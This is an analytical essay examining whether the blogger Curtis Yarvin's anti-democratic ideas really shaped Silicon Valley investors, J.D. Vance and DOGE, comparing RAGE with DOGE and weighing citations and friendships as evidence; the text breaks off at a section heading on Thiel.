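# Is Curtis Yarvin's Influence on Tech Elites Overstated?

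## Who Curtis Yarvin is and what influence is claimed for him

Curtis Yarvin, born in 1973, is an American software developer and political blogger who wants to replace democratic government in the United States with a single ruler who has the powers of a company's chief executive. From 2007 he wrote under the name Mencius Moldbug. The school of anti-democratic and anti-egalitarian online writing that grew up around his blog is called neoreaction, or the Dark Enlightenment. For years it had a small readership, mostly programmers and disaffected libertarians. The influence thesis, which many journalists and some scholars now hold, is that Yarvin's anti-democratic ideas shape what leading technology investors, and officials close to them, believe or do. It mainly concerns the tech right, the founders and investors who moved toward Donald Trump or the Republican right, most visibly from 2024.

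### The blogger and the program

Yarvin, the son of an American diplomat, grew up partly abroad, skipped three grades, graduated from Brown University at 18 and dropped out of a computer science doctorate at Berkeley, according to Jamison and Dwoskin's *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*, a Washington Post report of May 2025. According to Kofman's *El complot neorreaccionario de Curtis Yarvin* (2025), the Spanish version of a New Yorker profile, he made about a million dollars when his employer went public, and spent part of it on an apartment and the rest on a private course of study in computing and political theory. He was close to becoming an ordinary libertarian when he came across the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who prefers monarchy to democracy. *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings*, a 2025 essay in The Bulwark, summarizes Hoppe's argument that elected politicians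 have an incentive to chase short-term gains, while a king can plan for the long term.

According to emptywheel's *Introduction To Series On Curtis Yarvin*, Yarvin's blog, *Unqualified Reservations*, ran from 2007 to 2014, and his newsletter *Gray Mirror* began in May 2020. The news site TechCrunch published the identity behind his pen name in 2013. A first volume drawn from *Gray Mirror* appeared in January 2025. That year The Bulwark counted nearly 61,000 subscribers across his two newsletters, a large audience for posts that can run to ten thousand words.

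Yarvin's program starts from the claim that the press and the universities, which he calls the Cathedral, in effect rule the country. In his account, nobody directs the Cathedral. People who produce and spread ideas are rewarded for ideas that justify somebody's use of power, so professors and journalists drift toward the same doctrine without conspiring. He argues, for example, that climate scientists and their political patrons promote the idea of a climate crisis because it would give them authority. On this account, elections do little to change who really governs.

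His remedy is to put all authority in one place. Yarvin says a bureaucracy "leaks" power because so many officials share it that any of them can claim credit for a success without having to answer for a failure. His first step toward fixing this is RAGE, "Retire All Government Employees". He was making the argument by 2008, and the acronym dates from about 2012. He wanted a change of regime rather than savings, and imagined the whole civil service leaving on full pay. That difference matters when comparing RAGE with DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led in 2025 as a cost-cutting effort.

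In a 120,000-word open letter published in installments in 2008, Yarvin called for liquidating democracy, the Constitution and the rule of law and handing power to a chief executive. Kofman reports that he suggested someone like Steve Jobs for the role, or Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who would later back his company. The new government would sell the public schools, destroy the universities, abolish the press and imprison what Yarvin called decivilized populations. It would also end foreign aid, security guarantees to allies and mass immigration. He proposed dividing the world into thousands of small sovereign states, each governed by its own joint-stock corporation "without regard to the residents' opinions".

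### Money and friendships

In 2013 Yarvin founded a company, Tlon, to develop Urbit, a computing platform he had begun in 2002. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, invested in Tlon. Yarvin puts the amount at $250,000, a figure the firm declined to discuss with Jamison and Dwoskin. They found that other early investors included Andreessen's firm and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Black, in *The Far-Right Guru Who Has Befriended Silicon Valley’s Extreme Factions*, also names both venture firms as backers. Because Tlon was a software business, these investments show that Thiel and Andreessen thought Yarvin worth backing, but not that they were funding monarchism.

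The personal ties are older than the company. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data firm Palantir, wrote in April 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. Yarvin publicly defended the essay, and the two later met. Balaji Srinivasan, an investor who later became a partner in Andreessen's firm, also befriended Yarvin after reading the blog. The friendships were discreet. In 2014 Thiel emailed Yarvin to ask how dangerous it would be if people linked them. Yarvin watched the 2016 election returns at Thiel's house and boasted in an email that he had been "coaching Thiel". At social gatherings he met two of Thiel's employees, J.D. Vance and Blake Masters, before either ran for the Senate. Vance, now vice president, has since cited Yarvin by name, and Andreessen has called him a friend. On the weekend of Trump's second inauguration, Yarvin spoke briefly with Vance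 at a party in Thiel's Washington mansion. He says he has never met Musk.

### A blueprint or a window

The influence thesis reached a wide public in August 2026 with *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy*, by Gil Durán, a journalist who spent about 15 years working for California Democrats. The book entered the *New York Times* bestseller list at number three and was still on it six weeks later, according to *Nerd Reich Redux with Gil Durán* (Troy, 2026). In *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026), Durán summarizes the book as being about a "cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who think it is their destiny to end democracy, with cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence as their weapons.

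Yarvin is a supporting figure in Durán's account. Durán's publisher, Simon & Schuster, traces the ideology to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg. They predicted that digital money and automation would break up nation states and raise a small, rich elite above them. Durán told Benson, in *It's all AI and bots and space travel*, that Thiel's embrace of that prophecy is the core of Durán's book, and Barrett (2026), in *Thinking About the ‘Tech Fascists’ and What to Do About Them*, found the book to be mostly about Thiel. Most of Durán's case could therefore hold even if Yarvin had no influence.

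Durán has made two claims about Yarvin, one much stronger than the other. He made the stronger one in a radio interview, Fresh Air's *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'* (2026). The host, Tonya Mosley, pointed out that by Durán's own account it is unclear whether Trump has ever heard of Yarvin, and asked how a blogger's idea had become federal policy. "Through the Silicon Valley donors," Durán answered. He said that the donors and Vance had carried RAGE to Washington, where it became DOGE, and he called Yarvin "the guy behind DOGE". He also described the cuts to USAID, the American foreign aid agency, as another of Yarvin's ideas put into practice.

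Others share Durán's view that Yarvin wrote a blueprint and that people are carrying it out. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard who debated Yarvin in May 2025, told Jamison and Dwoskin that there was "no question" his work offers a blueprint for DOGE, and two advisers to DOGE described his importance in similar terms. Emptywheel claims that Trump and his circle "just follow" Yarvin's plan for breaking the institutions that spread power. Academic work has begun to take his influence as a premise. *Reactionary Bricolage* (Rosenberg, 2026) justifies a close study of Yarvin's social theory partly by his influence on powerful figures in the administration.

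Durán's book *The Nerd Reich* makes the weaker claim that Yarvin matters because "he provides a window into the souls of men" who control a great deal of American wealth and power. Tanguay quotes the sentence in a review also titled *The Nerd Reich*. It does not claim that Yarvin influenced these men. Thiel could have held all his opinions before he read Yarvin's blog, and the blog would still help an outsider see what those opinions are. However, this applies to Thiel only if he shares Yarvin's views. If he only enjoyed the provocation or liked Yarvin's software, the blog would not show what he believes.

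Another modest version of the claim still gives Yarvin a small causal role. According to The Bulwark, he devised no master plan and probably has no "real, specific influence", but he helped to build a "permission structure", a set of justifications that lets people change their views and conduct. In this account, his theory of the Cathedral gave investors a grand reason to turn on progressive culture, his libertarian writing provided an excuse for almost indiscriminate cuts to government, and his monarchism made a domineering president easier to tolerate. This claim is more careful and more plausible than the one Durán made on the radio. It is also harder to test, because it concerns what people felt free to do, and they may already have felt free to do it.

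### Four things "influence" can mean

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for four relations: exposure, agreement, adoption and causation.

Exposure means having read a writer. Srinivasan read Yarvin's blog and sought him out, so he was exposed to Yarvin's ideas, but that alone doesn't show what he thought of them.

Agreement means sharing the writer's views. Thiel agreed with Yarvin on a central point in his 2009 sentence about freedom and democracy, which he wrote before the two had met. A person can also agree with only some of Yarvin's views, for example by despising the civil service without wanting a king. It is also hard to know what Yarvin means. In one essay, he imagined turning San Francisco's unproductive residents into fuel for the city's buses, then said he was joking.

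Adoption means acting on Yarvin's program. He proposed ending foreign aid in 2008, and the Trump administration cut USAID in 2025. The people who made the cuts adopted part of his program only if they were working from his proposals. Opponents of foreign aid have long had many other reasons to cut it, and if those were the motive, the match is a coincidence.

Whether Yarvin caused people to act differently depends on what would have happened had he stuck to software. Joshua Tait, a historian of conservatism, thinks DOGE would probably have come into being anyway, but that Yarvin spent years supplying a justification for it and bears some responsibility. On Tait's view, Yarvin could have had readers, sympathizers and even disciples inside DOGE without having caused it. Yarvin may also have taken ideas from the people he is said to influence. Kofman, in The New Yorker's *The Man Who Thinks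 Trump Should Be King* (2025), says that Yarvin's influence on the right "maybe can't be overstated", but adds that he gets many of his ideas from talking to powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington.

The blueprint version of the thesis requires all four relations to hold, either among the donors or among the officials they supposedly reached. The window version requires agreement and, for practical purposes, exposure. Critics dispute different steps in this sequence, so an objection can refute the blueprint version without affecting the window version.

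One reply is that Yarvin changed little, which disputes that he caused the changes credited to him and often that his ideas were adopted at all. Read's *Is Curtis Yarvin influential* makes this case most fully. It argues that conservatives had complained about bureaucracy, liberal culture and weak executive power for 40 years without needing Yarvin to explain them, and that the administration is not pursuing a recognizably "Yarvinite" program. These arguments do not undermine the claim about the Overton window.

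Another reply is that people can cite or befriend a writer without agreeing with him, and can agree with some of his ideas without adopting his program. Those who make this reply accuse the other side of arguing from guilt by association, the error of treating a link to someone with bad views as enough to show that a person shares them. The reply threatens both versions of the thesis because so much of the evidence consists of dinners, investments and friendly remarks.

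The remaining reply is that the tech right wants deregulation and growth, not an end to democracy, and so doesn't share Yarvin's goal. If that is correct, an investor who praises RAGE may share only Yarvin's dislike of federal agencies. This would weaken the window version most, because its only support is agreement about the goal.

The people who think Yarvin is overrated are a mixed group, and several of the most thorough have no sympathy for Trump or the tech right. Read, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, calls the president a "senescent troll", and The Bulwark is run by opponents of Trump, many of them former Republicans. The philosopher Antón Barba-Kay counts Allen as a mentor and friend and thought Yarvin was hopelessly outclassed in his debate with Allen. Yet Barba-Kay's *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment* (2025) calls the evidence that anyone in the administration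 is carrying out Yarvin's program "scant and exaggerated", and places his importance in a style of online politics that others have copied. VICE's *The Dark Dreams of Curtis Yarvin, Trump 2.0's Big Tech Preachertroll* uses the line "it's not quite that deep" in its headline treatment. Yarvin himself told the *New York Times* that talk of his friendship with Vance is "definitely overstated", though he has his own reasons to protect the vice president.

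Objections come from the right as well. When The Bulwark ran a hostile review of *The Nerd Reich*, Troy reports, Durán replied that the reviewer was a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. The affiliation is relevant, but pointing it out does not answer the reviewer's arguments, and Durán could not make the same reply to Read or Barba-Kay.

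## Did Yarvin's writing change what powerful people did?

In January 2025, the week of Trump's second inauguration, Read responded to a long interview with Yarvin in the *New York Times* by arguing that Yarvin had changed little. He accepts that Thiel, Andreessen and Vance have all cited Yarvin with approval, but he thinks the amount of commentary on Yarvin far exceeds any effect Yarvin has had on politics. He compares him to a baseball prospect whom people write about for years and who still can't make the team.

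### Old ideas in a new package

Read thinks Yarvin took worries that conservatives had aired for 40 years and repackaged them for people who read blogs. The whole right shared those worries, so a journalist can always find some link between what Trump does and what Yarvin wrote. But greed, convenience or any of several rival ideologies would explain the same acts equally well. DOGE, for example, might be a diluted version of Yarvin's RAGE proposal or the latest round of a long business-led campaign against bureaucracy.

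Read does not document the 40-year history, but The Bulwark fills in some of it. In its earliest days, the conservative magazine *National Review* ran a column called "The Liberal Line", whose joke was that liberals followed a party line as Communists did. One of the magazine's editors, James Burnham, whom Yarvin openly cites, taught that political ideals mostly serve to justify the rule of an elite. Since the 1980s, Burnham's followers have applied this argument to liberalism and bureaucracy.

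So the premise is sound, but it is not enough to prove Read's conclusion. The Bulwark also describes Yarvin as a conduit for ideas from radical libertarian and authoritarian writers into Silicon Valley. A programmer who would never have read Burnham may have found the argument on Yarvin's blog, so an unoriginal writer can still be the reason a particular reader holds a view. Likewise, rival explanations make a resemblance between a policy and a blog post poor evidence of influence, but they do not rule influence out. Settling the question requires testimony from the people who acted, or some feature of the policy that only Yarvin had proposed.

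Read also suspects that journalists have the direction of influence backwards. He thinks Thiel already has a will to power and Yarvin supplies the intellectual cover. He is reassured by one of Yarvin's answers in the *Times* interview, which he finds feeble for an intellectual godfather. When pressed to name anyone he was in touch with about the presidential transition, Yarvin said he had sent Andreessen an excerpt from the diary of Harold Ickes, Franklin Roosevelt's interior secretary. The excerpt described a 1933 cabinet meeting at which Roosevelt went through a list of public works himself.

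Read concludes that if Yarvin has any influence, it is among the aides and junior administrators who treat his posts as serious political philosophy. This concession is more significant than Read suggests, because DOGE sent small groups of loyalists into federal agencies, where quite junior people could do a great deal. Read was also writing before DOGE had done much, so his claim that Yarvin had no clear wins was partly a forecast.

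### Yarvin as a witness

Yarvin agrees with much of this. He has called talk of his friendship with Vance "definitely overstated", and he told the *Times* "I'm an outsider, man" and said that his ideas circulate mostly through staffers who spend their time online. He told Politico later that month that he had run into Vance once since the election, at a party, where Vance greeted him with the words "reactionary fascist" (Durán quotes the interview in The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'*). He told Jamison and Dwoskin that he had never met Musk. When a young critic told him after his debate with Allen at Harvard that Musk was fulfilling the neoreactionary dream, Yarvin said no, then added, "I wish."

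Yarvin has reasons to play down his importance. Read suspects he does it as a favor to Vance and Trump, and The Bulwark suggests he fears that DOGE's blunders will damage his own reputation. In private he has played his importance up, as in his 2016 email about "coaching Thiel". Allen told Jamison and Dwoskin that Yarvin contradicts himself so often that it was unclear whether "he's a reliable witness to his own views". His conduct around the inauguration gives some grounds for that doubt. He told the *Times* he didn't expect to attend, then spent the weekend at exclusive parties in Washington and, by his own account, had lunch with Michael Anton, a senior State Department official.

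His distance from Musk did not last either. The New York Times' *Elon Musk consulted Curtis Yarvin, right-wing thinker, on third party* (2025) reports that the two men spoke in early July about the political party Musk was then thinking of founding. The report relies on two anonymous people who had heard about the conversation. Musk's representative did not immediately reply, and Yarvin declined an interview. The report is good evidence that Musk thought Yarvin worth consulting, on a subject in which Yarvin had no particular expertise, but it gives no sign that Musk took his advice. Yarvin has wanted more automated voting by phone app, while Musk wants only hand-counted paper ballots. The conversation came months after DOGE's main cuts, so it cannot help explain them.

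Some of Yarvin's statements deserve more trust than others. Outsiders can hardly check how close he is to Vance, but they can compare his complaints about DOGE with his earlier writing. The complaints are consistent with it, because he had argued since 2008 that the point of removing civil servants was to change the regime. His "I wish" is therefore believable as a judgment of the result. He isn't denying influence, since people who have read an author closely can still disappoint him. His remark about staffers is closer to an admission.

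### What the DOGE advisers said

The best evidence against Read appeared in May 2025, when two people who had advised DOGE spoke to Jamison and Dwoskin, who named neither. One, who was not authorized to describe the group's work and asked for anonymity, said Yarvin had given "the most crisp articulation" of what DOGE was trying to achieve. One of the two, though Jamison and Dwoskin do not say which, called it "an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin" and said DOGE's people had used "the Curtis theory" to embolden staff on the ground, even if they could not admit it in public.

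Neither adviser claimed that Yarvin was directing anything. One ridiculed the notion that Musk, Vance, Andreessen and Trump had sat at dinner at Mar-a-Lago and decided to put Yarvin's ideas into practice. "It's more like, Yarvin is the brain," this person said. Both agreed that his writing had encouraged some of Musk's lieutenants to see budget cuts as part of a larger ideological project. Jamison and Dwoskin also found a plausible way for his ideas to have reached DOGE. Two people familiar with its formation told them that Andreessen, Yarvin's friend and early investor, had helped recruit its staff.

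This testimony is strong evidence of exposure to Yarvin's writing. It also contradicts Read, who expected Yarvin's readers to be low-level aides, whereas the adviser said they held policymaking roles. There is also some evidence of agreement with Yarvin's ideas. One adviser described an alliance of media, universities and government and said that DOGE wanted to lessen the power of "the cathedral", Yarvin's term for that alliance.

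The testimony is much weaker evidence of causation. A writer who states an aim clearly may only be putting into words what people already want. "Everyone" is imprecise, and two unnamed insiders cannot vouch for what a whole staff had read or believed. If DOGE's leaders could not publicly admit Yarvin's influence, that would explain why there is so little other evidence of it, but it also makes the claim hard to check. Emerson Brooking, who studies online extremism at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the reporters that DOGE employees liked Yarvin because his start-up language let them believe they were running a start-up and not dismantling a country. If Brooking is right, the staff picked a writer who made their work look better, much as Read thinks Thiel did.

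### RAGE and DOGE compared

If Yarvin shaped DOGE, his influence should be clearest where his proposal differed from everyone else's. RAGE and DOGE both targeted the career civil service. Yarvin predicted in 2008 that nine in ten officials would gladly retire on full pay. The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley* describes RAGE as a purge of the old operating system that clears the way for technocrats to seize power. DOGE forced out thousands of people and slashed programs, but left the civil service in place. Musk fell far short of the $2 trillion in savings he promised, and saving money was never Yarvin's aim.

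The nearest match is the administration's offer in late January 2025 to pay most federal employees until the end of September if they agreed to resign. About 75,000 of roughly two million accepted in the first round, far fewer than nine in ten. Musk also had a closer model than a blog post from 2008 in the ultimatum he sent to Twitter's staff in 2022, just after he bought the company. The email announcing the federal offer had the same subject line, "Fork in the Road".

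Other people had been trying to shrink or control the civil service for decades. In 1982 Ronald Reagan set up a commission of business executives under the industrialist J. Peter Grace to find government waste. In October 2020 Trump signed an executive order, known as Schedule F, that would have stripped many policy officials of their job protection. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, then organized Project 2025, a program for a second Trump term. In a July 2024 radio discussion that The Nerd Reich reprints, the Politico reporter Ian Ward said that thinkers such as Yarvin offered theoretical justifications and few concrete policies. Durán replied that there was a plan, "It's called Project 2025", and that it involved firing up to 500,000 officials. Although he thought Silicon Valley's ideas had merged into Project 2025, his answer is hard to reconcile with his later description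 of Yarvin as "the guy behind DOGE".

On science, the administration did close to the opposite of what Yarvin advised. It froze funding and fired staff at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, and leading scientists left. Yarvin thinks of scientists as a kind of nobility that a new king must win over, and he would have given skilled researchers more money with less paperwork. The administration's policy on foreign aid was closer to his program, which The New Yorker says includes abolishing that aid as well as RAGE, but hostility to foreign aid is common on the American right.

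DOGE did what Yarvin proposed only where many others had asked for the same thing, and it departed from the proposals that were his alone. That supports Read better than his own argument from rival explanations does. The main exception is the adviser's talk of the cathedral. Foreign aid takes up about one percent of the federal budget, so people who only wanted to save $2 trillion had little reason to hit USAID so early and so hard. People fighting a hostile establishment had more reason to, but ordinary conservative dislike of aid agencies and universities would also explain it. Yarvin probably affected how some of DOGE's staff understood their work, and he may have affected which agencies they went after most eagerly, but there is no good evidence that he affected more than that.

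### A justification for what would have happened anyway

Tait thinks DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin, but still told Jamison and Dwoskin that Yarvin "does own DOGE". That position fits this evidence fairly well. A person who spends years arguing for an act can share the blame for it even if others would have done it without him. Allen goes further than Tait. She sees DOGE's failures as failures of Yarvin's theory, and finds it odd that he complains about them.

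The Bulwark reaches a similar view with its idea of a "permission structure". It argues that the administration mostly follows Trump's instincts and the advice of those closest to him, and that Yarvin's ideas happen to line up with both. One of Yarvin's posts from 2022 shows how the permission might work. He imagined Trump returning to office and taking all the power at once, "completely legally". Congress could pass any bill and the courts could have any opinion, and the president would respect them but not be bound to obey. A reader persuaded by this would be less troubled by a president who ignored a court order.

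The Bulwark does not name anyone who held back until they read Yarvin, so it does not show that such permission changed what anyone did. Andreessen's history suggests that contact with Yarvin was not enough. His firm was an early investor in Yarvin's company, yet Jamison and Dwoskin describe him as a longtime moderate who became a Trump donor only around 2024. Something else must have prompted the change, and business interests are an obvious candidate. Yarvin's arguments may still have been useful to him once he wanted reasons for it, which would make them a small contributing cause at most.

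### Neoreaction after Trump

Scott Alexander, a blogger, wrote a 30,000-word rebuttal of neoreaction in 2013. Ten years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, he called the movement "stillborn", a few hundred people on the internet playing at monarchy. Neoreactionaries believed that ordinary voters were easily swayed by left-wing demagogues and needed competent right-wing elites to rule them. In 2013, just after Mitt Romney's campaign, this looked like a possible future for conservatism. Then Trump won by attacking elites on behalf of ordinary people. Young conservatives who wanted something edgier than the Republican leadership joined the alt-right, which was populist and ironic and communicated in memes, while neoreactionaries wrote 10,000-word essays full of statistics. UnHerd likewise describes neoreaction as quickly overshadowed by the alt-right.

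Alexander adds that better movements adopted neoreaction's attractive ideas. People who wanted more housing, new cities with their own rules, or an end to progressive orthodoxy no longer had to support monarchy too. By Alexander's reading, Yarvin began to praise democracy because voters can use it to install a strong leader like Roosevelt.

This is persuasive as an account of the movement, but it is weaker evidence about Yarvin's influence, because a writer can stay influential after his movement fades. Alexander also wrote it in about 2023, before the tech right joined Trump's coalition. Elitism and populism looked less clearly opposed after 2025, when Trump, a populist, put Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, in charge of cutting the government.

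Alexander returned to the subject in "Moldbug Sold Out", which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) released as a reading in May. The journalist Cathy Young had just called Yarvin an ill-informed pseudo-intellectual, and his fans had replied that his older work answered her objections. Alexander thought both sides were right. He wrote that in the late 2000s Yarvin had admitted that the dictatorships of the twentieth century were horrifying and had looked for inventive ways to fix their weaknesses, but that he had since sold out. If Alexander is right, the politics of the Trump years changed Yarvin at least as much as the reverse.

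### Yarvin's verdict, and Beauchamp's

Yarvin soured on the second Trump administration early. In March 2025, according to emptywheel's *Yarvin On Trump And His Henchmen*, he gave it a C-. He wrote that it consisted of barbarians who wanted to destroy things and mandarins who wanted to run them, and that neither had a plan. But he praised how Trump's people had turned the US Digital Service, an existing government technology office, into DOGE. By the fall he was writing that the second Trump revolution "is failing because it deserves to fail", in a post that *Curtis Yarvin Was Right About Everything* (Carter, 2026) quotes at length. Carter believes that Yarvin helped carry authoritarian ideas into the Republican Party, but agrees with him that Trump's people never seriously meant to end democracy. He points out that they did not round up hostile judges or build camps for their opponents.

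In August 2026 Yarvin published an essay that divides politics into "petty" and "grand". Petty politics runs on obedience and regular procedure, and he thinks it always stalls. In grand politics anything can change, including the form of government. He applied much the same standard after the Republicans lost the midterm elections that November. In *The midterm postmortem*, Yarvin (2026) wrote that a Republican president "has no power to do anything significant" because Congress really runs the executive branch. In his view, real power would require either a Congress that rubber-stamps White House bills or a new reading of the Constitution that frees the president from Congress and the courts. He advised Trump to resign so that Vance could run in 2028 as the incumbent.

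Yarvin's specific objections are better evidence than his disappointment alone, which proves little because he wants a monarchy and will count anything less as failure. He called the "Project 2025" method of tinkering with executive orders counterproductive, and dismissed savings as vanity unless they weakened the other side. USAID was the only cut he singled out as having done that. By his account, the administration spent much of its effort on things he considers useless or worse, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was following his plan.

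Beauchamp (2026), in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, accepts that Yarvin is influential but criticizes his ideas. He counts Vance, Thiel and Musk among the people Yarvin has influenced, although for Musk he links only to the report about the third party. Beauchamp looked for arguments in both 2026 essays and found almost none. Yarvin writes, for instance, that an American election is a war because it is a contest for power, but every election is a contest for power. He predicts that a Democratic victory in 2028 will probably produce a permanent one-party state and offers no evidence. He also claims that Congress runs the executive branch, ignoring 30 years in which presidents have gained power.

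Poor arguments can still move people, so Beauchamp's criticism does not count against the claim that Yarvin was influential. It does suggest what kind of influence is likely, because nobody can carry out instructions as vague as the ones Beauchamp describes, but people can easily use vague, dramatic writing as an excuse. RAGE was more definite, so it can be meaningfully compared with DOGE. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Am I Supposed To Take Curtis Yarvin Seriously?*, was just as scornful of the *Times* interview in January 2025. He asked exactly which of Yarvin's ideas Andreessen and Vance agree with, and why.

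## Does citing or befriending Yarvin show agreement with him?

Drezner asks about agreement with Yarvin, and most of the evidence journalists offer for it consists of friendships, investments and citations. Some commentators infer shared belief directly from such links. In *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, a podcast episode from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the hosts say that the ideology has "infected" Vance through Thiel and "infiltrated" Silicon Valley.

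Critics of this reasoning call it guilt by association. It is hard to find a conservative or libertarian writer who sets their argument out in full, but its steps are roughly these:

1. The evidence that leading technology investors share Yarvin's aims consists mostly of links to him. They have read, cited, befriended or funded him.
2. People often read, cite, befriend and fund writers whose aims they reject.
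3. So the links do not show that these investors share Yarvin's aims.

Citing or befriending Yarvin does not prove agreement with him, but it is still some evidence of it. Many people who subscribe to a socialist magazine are not socialists, but a subscriber is more likely to be one than a stranger is. The limits of this evidence also matter more for some people than others. The evidence about Andreessen is mostly such links, while Thiel and Vance have said enough themselves for a critic to argue from their own words.

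### A critic whom readers took for a convert

Alexander's experience is the clearest case of people mistaking engagement for agreement. He published a long rebuttal of neoreaction. By his own account on Astral Codex Ten, the movement's supporters decided that anyone who engaged with it at such length must like it, and they commented on his blog for years. Its enemies drew the same conclusion, harassed him and tried to get him cancelled. Ten years later, he tentatively concluded that writing the rebuttal had not been worth the trouble.

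Alexander's case shows that someone can link to Yarvin conspicuously and still disagree with him in public. It is weaker evidence about Andreessen or Thiel, because neither has published a long rebuttal. Alexander also gives a reason to take links seriously. He thinks neoreaction mixed a few interesting ideas with many terrible ones, and that some decent people accepted all of them because they had never met the interesting ones anywhere else. A reader drawn in by the complaint that America no longer builds cheap housing, for example, might have come to accept the authoritarianism too. Drezner describes the opposite problem, the difficulty of rejecting an extreme system of this kind without also rejecting the plausible assumptions it starts from. Both remarks suggest that Yarvin's readers often agree with only part of what he says, and a citation without comment doesn't show which part.

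### How much a citation should count

Praise for Yarvin's diagnosis, that unaccountable institutions run the country, is weak evidence that the speaker wants his remedy, a king. Repeated citations are better evidence of agreement than a single remark, which may only mean that the speaker remembered a good phrase.

A speaker who cites Yarvin but adds that he is wrong about monarchy has made their disagreement on that point as clear as words can. Silence is harder to interpret, since people often quote a line without disowning its author's other opinions. The person's later actions can outweigh what they said or left unsaid. If an investor cites Yarvin and then funds a campaign to free presidents from court rulings, the funding is much better evidence of agreement than the citation.

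As an invented example, suppose 10 of 100 investors want to end elections. Eight of those 10 cite Yarvin, and so do 18 of the other 90. Of the 26 who cite him, then, 8 want to end elections.

| | Want to end elections | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite Yarvin | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Do not cite Yarvin | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

An investor picked at random has a 10% probability of wanting to end elections. Among the 26 investors who cite Yarvin, 8 want to, or 31%. Citing him is therefore real evidence that an investor holds this view, since the probability is roughly three times as high, but 18 of the 26 do not hold it.

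Now suppose that a citer has also done something five times as common among investors who want to end elections as among other investors. The odds that a citer wants to end elections were 8 to 18. Multiplying the 8 by five makes them 40 to 18, a probability of 69%. Wanting to end elections was unlikely given the citation alone, but it is likely given both facts, even though neither is conclusive.

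The multiplication is valid only if the two facts are independent within each group, meaning that people who cite Yarvin are no more likely than others in their group to have done the second thing. Friendship with Yarvin probably isn't independent of citing him, because people tend to quote their friends. If an investor has funded Yarvin's company, dined with him and quoted him, those three facts together are little more evidence of agreement than one of them alone.

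The answer also depends on how many people cite Yarvin for harmless reasons. If 45 of the 90 quoted him because they enjoyed his complaints about bureaucracy, a citation would raise the probability only from 10% to 15%. The example shows why both sides can be partly right about the same citation, but not how many people on the tech right want to end elections, because nobody knows the true figures for that group.

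### What Yarvin thinks his readers share

Yarvin himself gave the objection some of its best support in his January 2025 interview with the *New York Times*. He doubted that his readers in Silicon Valley want a monarchy, and noted that Musk had favored direct democracy for a settlement on Mars. According to the edited text that UnHerd quotes, Yarvin said that people on the right really share "not a positive belief" but an absence of belief. A writer usually gains by claiming followers, so his doubt that his readers want his main proposal carries some weight.

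This evidence is weak, because Yarvin had reasons to protect his powerful friends and Musk's preference about the government of Mars commits him to nothing. The larger problem is that Yarvin may have been trying to weaken people's beliefs rather than win their agreement. UnHerd calls the interview a masterclass in persuasion by disenchantment. On that view, he tries to make people stop believing in the institutions they grew up with, and he can succeed without converting anyone to monarchy. A reader who has stopped believing in elections won't campaign to abolish them, but may not object much if someone else does.

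The interview therefore supports the objection about monarchy, but does little to support it about whether these readers still value democracy.

### Andreessen's "great line"

In January 2025 Andreessen, then helping DOGE as what he called an unpaid intern, gave an interview to Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He complained that the federal government had between 450 and 500 agencies, some with their own judges, and that the Constitution doesn't provide for independent agencies. He then credited "a friend of mine, Curtis Yarvin" with the "great line" that Americans live under "the 80 year evolution of FDR's personal monarchy, but without FDR". Andreessen explained that Roosevelt had turned a small federal government into a sprawling bureaucracy, which then kept growing on its own.

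The line describes a problem, and people who accept that description can favor opposite solutions. Yarvin would put another Roosevelt in charge, while a libertarian would dismantle what Roosevelt built. Earlier in the interview, Robinson had played a clip of the economist Milton Friedman proposing the libertarian solution, cutting 14 cabinet departments to four and a half. Musk had reposted the clip as the DOGE agenda.

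Andreessen himself argued that recent Supreme Court decisions require the executive branch to stop doing things that Congress never authorized. That argument relies on the courts and the Constitution, which Yarvin once proposed to liquidate. But Andreessen also questioned whether the law should require a president to spend all the money that Congress appropriates. Removing that requirement would give the president more power, though conservatives had wanted to do so for decades. When Robinson suggested that Andreessen was describing a "renewal of democracy", Andreessen replied "Yes, 100%, clearly." Because Robinson supplied the phrase, the reply is only weak evidence that Andreessen doesn't favor Yarvin's remedy.

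A few weeks earlier, Andreessen had made a more radical argument, which he credited to Burnham rather than Yarvin. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he told the journalist Bari Weiss that "Democracy is never actually a thing", because small groups can organize and large majorities cannot. He called the belief that voters are in charge a myth, and said that the United States is an oligarchy like every other society in history. He had found Burnham's books helpful during the six years he spent rebuilding his political outlook.

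Andreessen's most skeptical statement about democracy doesn't mention Yarvin, so a journalist who looked only for mentions of him would miss it. But the statement gives no reason to think Yarvin was its source. Yarvin's blog may have led Andreessen to Burnham, but Burnham was well known on the right long before the blog existed. Believing that elites always rule also doesn't commit anyone to abolishing elections. Andreessen had just given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump in an election, which suggests he thought elections made a difference.

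Andreessen does not appear to have said publicly whether he accepts or rejects Yarvin's monarchism. Without such a statement, the quotation is good evidence that he shares Yarvin's complaint about the federal bureaucracy, but does little to show that he shares Yarvin's other views.

His mention of Yarvin could still have helped Yarvin. The Bulwark argues that right-wing political staffers pick up Yarvin's ideas partly because of his influence, "both perceived and real", among technology people who spend their time online. If that is correct, a famous investor's praise helps Yarvin in Washington, even if the investor privately finds monarchy absurd. The guilt-by-association objection doesn't address this effect, because it concerns only what a link reveals about someone's beliefs.

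### Thiel in Yarvin's words and in his own

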